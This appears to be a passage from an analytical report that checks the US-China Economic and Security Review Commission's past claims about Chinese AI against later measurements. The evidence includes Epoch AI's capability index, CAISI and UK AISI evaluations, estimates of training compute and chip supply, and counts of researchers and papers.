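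Luong had mostly suggested ways to help the United States compete. She wanted Congress to consider a version of the Genesis Mission for manufacturing and logistics, more work on technical standards, and training for people who would use AI in ordinary jobs. The proposals on models and chips that Radio Free Asia highlighted from the annual report mainly aim to limit Chinese access and influence, though its article was only a short summary of 30 recommendations.

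### AGI after two years

In the Commission's 2026 paper *Two Loops*, Luong kept the muddled 2024 definition of AGI but used the term in a quite different argument. She took the Chinese expression for AGI to mean broadly capable AI, which Chinese policy ties to aims such as raising manufacturing productivity. Chan gave the House a similar account of Beijing's goals a few weeks later.

Like William Hannas, Luong pointed to Chinese researchers who hope to reach AGI through machines that act in the physical world. The draft of China's 15th Five-Year Plan called for exploring ways to develop general AI, including through "embodied" systems such as robots. She warned that the United States was relying on one route, scaling up language models, and could be unprepared if another one worked.

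The annual report of November 2026 has a different emphasis. None of its ten chapter titles mentions AGI, and neither do the recommendations in Radio Free Asia's summary or the findings that Stan and AsiaOne quoted, though the chapters may still mention it in passing. The glossary that the staff prepared for Congress has a list of terms about models, which defines "AI slop" but not "artificial general intelligence".

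## How the judgments compare with later measurements

Much of what the Commission has written about Chinese AI is too general to check. For example, its 2024 technology chapter opens with the claim that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor", but gives no date and no way to tell whether the balance has tipped. The eight claims below are more specific, or at least appear to be.

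| Year | Claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | China is on par with the United States in AI | Wrong |
| 2019 | China lacks AI talent compared with the United States | Borne out |
| 2023 | Chip smuggling is probably not viable for long | Wrong |
| 2024 | American models lead, by about a year or more | Borne out |
| 2024 | The United States leads in total computing power | Borne out |
| 2024 | China is unlikely to catch up in making high-end AI chips at scale with its current technology | Borne out so far |
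| 2024 | China has the advantage in the quantity of data about its citizens | Too vague |
| 2025 | China is deploying robots and unmanned systems at scale across its military | Too vague |

### The gap between models

The research institute Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since early 2023, it calculates how long ago the leading American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day. Up to December 2025, every model at the frontier was American. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

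The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. The Commission cited three estimates that year. Two implied a lag of about a year, which was roughly right, while Joe Tsai's estimate of two years or more was too high. The measurements support the Commission's overall judgment that the United States led.

In 2017, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that China, led by Baidu, was level with the United States in AI. That finding holds up less well. Epoch's scores start in January 2023, so they can't show where the two countries stood in 2017, but the Commission's own indicators put the United States ahead at the time. This weakens the argument that China was level in the AI of that period, such as speech recognition, and lost ground when language models took over. Even if the finding is read as an early prediction, China had still not reached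 parity more than eight years later. The strongest Chinese models in the 2026 tests came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai rather than Baidu.

### How test scores become a lag in months

On 7 April 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scores 149.9 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0, and Epoch treats scores within one point as equal. No American model beat GPT-5 by more than that until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. By the time GLM-5.1 appeared, the best American score was 157.7, from GPT-5.4 Pro.

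These numbers support at least three answers to how far behind GLM-5.1 was.

| Way of counting | Lag |
|---|---|
| From the last day the American record was no higher | Under 5 months |
| From the day an American model first reached that score | 8 months |
| From the difference in points, at the frontier's average pace | About 7 months |

The first method, which Epoch AI uses to compare the two countries, puts GLM-5.1 level with the American frontier of mid-November, while the second puts it level with the frontier of early August. The third converts the gap in points into time. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 7.8-point lead was equal to about seven months of progress. The answers differ because the American record did not change for three months and then jumped.

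The same problem affects published averages. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were on average four months and eight points behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026. At the average pace of improvement, gaining eight points would take about seven months rather than four. Epoch AI compared open and closed models, not countries, but this is a reasonable substitute because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed.

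The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1. At the bottom of that range, the model would be eight months behind even by the first rule, and at the top it would be level with the best American model. This range exaggerates the uncertainty, because other models' ranges extend upward in much the same way, so their errors are probably shared. But a gap of one or two months on this index still means very little. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose by almost two points between two versions of the index, even though the model hadn't changed.

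### One model on different tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, but would be about two months behind if measured on the tests DeepSeek chose.

CAISI borrowed its method from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

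p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

CAISI fits θ and δ to all the results, then puts the capabilities on a scale where every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 13, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI estimated the gap in months by finding an American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which was eight months old. On DeepSeek's tests, the closest matches were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Some of CAISI's results explain the difference.

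| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

All three models score close to full marks in mathematics, so those results can't show whether V4 Pro has caught up with Opus 4.6. The gaps are wider on the harder tests, especially PortBench, which CAISI built itself and has not published.

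Developers can train for a public test, either deliberately or by accident when its questions end up in their training data. A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, also found a larger lag on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six). This doesn't prove that Chinese developers are gaming the public tests, because private tests often measure different skills, such as working through a long task with software tools, and Chinese models may simply be worse at those. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was behind even older American models at hacking and software engineering tasks of this kind.

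CAISI and Epoch also disagree in part because they count the lag differently. Under Epoch's rule, a model that matched GPT-5 in late April would be about five months behind, not eight.

CAISI is not a neutral party. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls. When NIST announced its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed "American AI dominates". As precautions with V4 Pro, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. But outsiders still can't repeat the private tests.

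Some sources report the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance report finds* (2026), an AI-written digest. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 scored about 4 percent higher than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model from the same month. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 37 percent lower than GPT-5.5. The two comparisons use different Chinese models, but most of the difference between 4 and 37 percent comes from where each scale starts. A small percentage is therefore poor evidence of "near parity" unless one knows what a percentage point represents on that scale.

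### Private models and the arrival of Kimi K3

Outsiders can only test the models that companies let them use, so public scores can understate the gap between US and Chinese models. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, puts the true gap at about six months. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on Artificial Analysis's index, which suggests a gap of under two months. But the comment notes that Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos, running internally in February, and that Moonshot had probably released Kimi K2.6 within weeks of finishing it.

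The adjustment is reasonable, but it involves guessing when each company finished its work. It could also be in the opposite direction if a Chinese company were holding back a strong model, as Mike Kuiken assumed in 2025.

A new Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, made the American lead look much smaller when it was announced on 16 July 2026. It placed ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted results on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, and found that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5, the best American model, on 12. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* gave a more moderate estimate, that the gap had been six to nine months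 and had shrunk to perhaps three to five.

A week later CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which K3 was much further behind on hacking tests. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. Another test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so on about half of the flaws. The testers called these results preliminary because they had used only a few benchmarks. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the tests compare what the models can do rather than what the public versions will do.

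Other tests by the British institute suggest that the gap in hacking had been closing before K3. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the institute found two Chinese open models performing like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch's estimate of the lag for open models in general rose slightly, from three months in its October 2025 analysis to four in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). Neither change is large compared with the differences between methods.

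Most of these measurements are consistent with Chinese models being about four to eight months behind US models on general tests in mid-2026. The lag is smaller on tests that developers choose for themselves and probably larger on long, difficult tasks. Chinese models still trail, but by much less than the Commission described in 2024.

### Compute and chips

In 2024 the Commission found that the United States led in compute, but it gave no national totals. Epoch AI's estimates of how many calculations went into training each model offer a partial check. Its 2026 table lists 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about eleven times as many. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure "speculative", because estimating a closed model takes more guesswork than estimating an open one like Kimi K2.5, where outsiders can make a fair estimate from the model's size and the amount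 of text it was trained on.

These figures cover individual models, so they leave out experiments, abandoned training runs and the chips used to serve customers. But they are consistent with the large American lead in data center spending that Ngor Luong described in March 2026. The conclusion would hold even if the true ratio were several times smaller.

The Commission's doubts about Chinese chips have also held up so far. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. American companies were already buying Nvidia's better chips on roughly that scale in 2024. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls were working, so the behavior of Chinese buyers may be more reliable evidence. A university under American sanctions was still buying Nvidia's H200 in 2026, and it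 would have had little reason to do so if Chinese chips were as good and as easy to get. However, the Commission qualified its claim with the phrase "with its current technology", which makes the claim harder to disprove, and two years is a short time to test it.

The Commission's 2023 prediction about smuggling appears to have been wrong. In 2026, Reuters found Chinese projects using restricted Nvidia chips. Some of those chips may not have been smuggled, and the Commission never defined "long" in its prediction. But there were still enough ways around the rules in 2026 to supply large projects.

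### Researchers and papers

In 2019 the Commission found that China had less AI talent than the United States. MacroPolo's count of where leading researchers worked that year clearly supports this, and is better evidence than a count of degrees. By 2022 China's share of the very best researchers had at least quadrupled, so the finding was right when it was made but was quickly going out of date.

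China produced 41 percent of top AI papers, according to Caixin Global's digest of the 2026 AI Index. This is a big change from the figures Jeffrey Ding gave the Commission in 2019, which showed that Chinese papers drew fewer citations than the world average. However, the share of top papers and the average number of citations are different measures.

Companies that keep their best methods secret don't publish them, so an American laboratory can be ahead in practice and hardly appear in a count of papers. China's lead in top papers is therefore not enough to conclude that it has the best researchers. In the 2026 results, China was first in top papers but still months behind in models, which fits the Commission's 2023 warning about relying on publications.

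### Data and military use

The Commission supported its claim about data with a 2019 forecast of data volume. Even if that forecast turned out exactly right, a larger volume of data wouldn't show that China had an advantage in AI. Testing for an advantage would require training otherwise identical models on each country's data and comparing them on the same tasks.

The 2025 claim about military robots and unmanned systems used the phrase "at scale", which could mean hundreds of machines or hundreds of thousands, and the chapter gave no count. The American navy and army also use many unmanned vehicles, and people steer many of them remotely. A useful claim would specify the type of machine, how much it can do without an operator, and roughly how many units have that ability.

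The hacking tests come closest to a public measurement of Chinese AI with clear military value. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in. No one was defending the simulated network, so it was an easier target than a military network would be. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, which would make it available to the PLA, other armed forces and criminals, but the tests don't show whether any of them uses it.

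### Errors in both directions

The Commission's clearest overestimate of China was its 2017 claim of parity. Its smuggling prediction underestimated China, because it expected the controls to cut off China's access to chips more completely than they did. Two omissions also made Chinese developers look weaker than they were. The 2023 report named no Chinese language model, and the 2024 technology chapter left out DeepSeek two months before R1 came out. According to *How far behind are open models?*, open models came closest to closed ones in January 2025, when R1 was released, so readers who relied on the 2024 chapter would have been poorly prepared for how small the gap had become.

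Of the eight claims, four were borne out, two were wrong and two were too vague to judge, but these counts don't give an accuracy rate for the Commission. It has made hundreds of statements about Chinese AI since 2017, and these eight were chosen partly because later evidence exists for most of them. Choosing claims this way favors models and chips over subjects like military command. Four of the eight also come from a single chapter in 2024. Three of those, on models, compute and chips, are closer to one success than to three, because a country with fewer good chips will usually have less compute and somewhat weaker models.

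Most of the eight judgments also describe the situation at the time rather than make a prediction. It is much easier to say correctly who is ahead now than who will be ahead in three years. Of the two forecasts, one was wrong and the other has been tested for only two years. To judge how well the Commission forecasts, someone would need to collect all its forecasts before knowing how they turned out, and compare them with those of intelligence agencies, research firms and Chinese analysts on the same questions.
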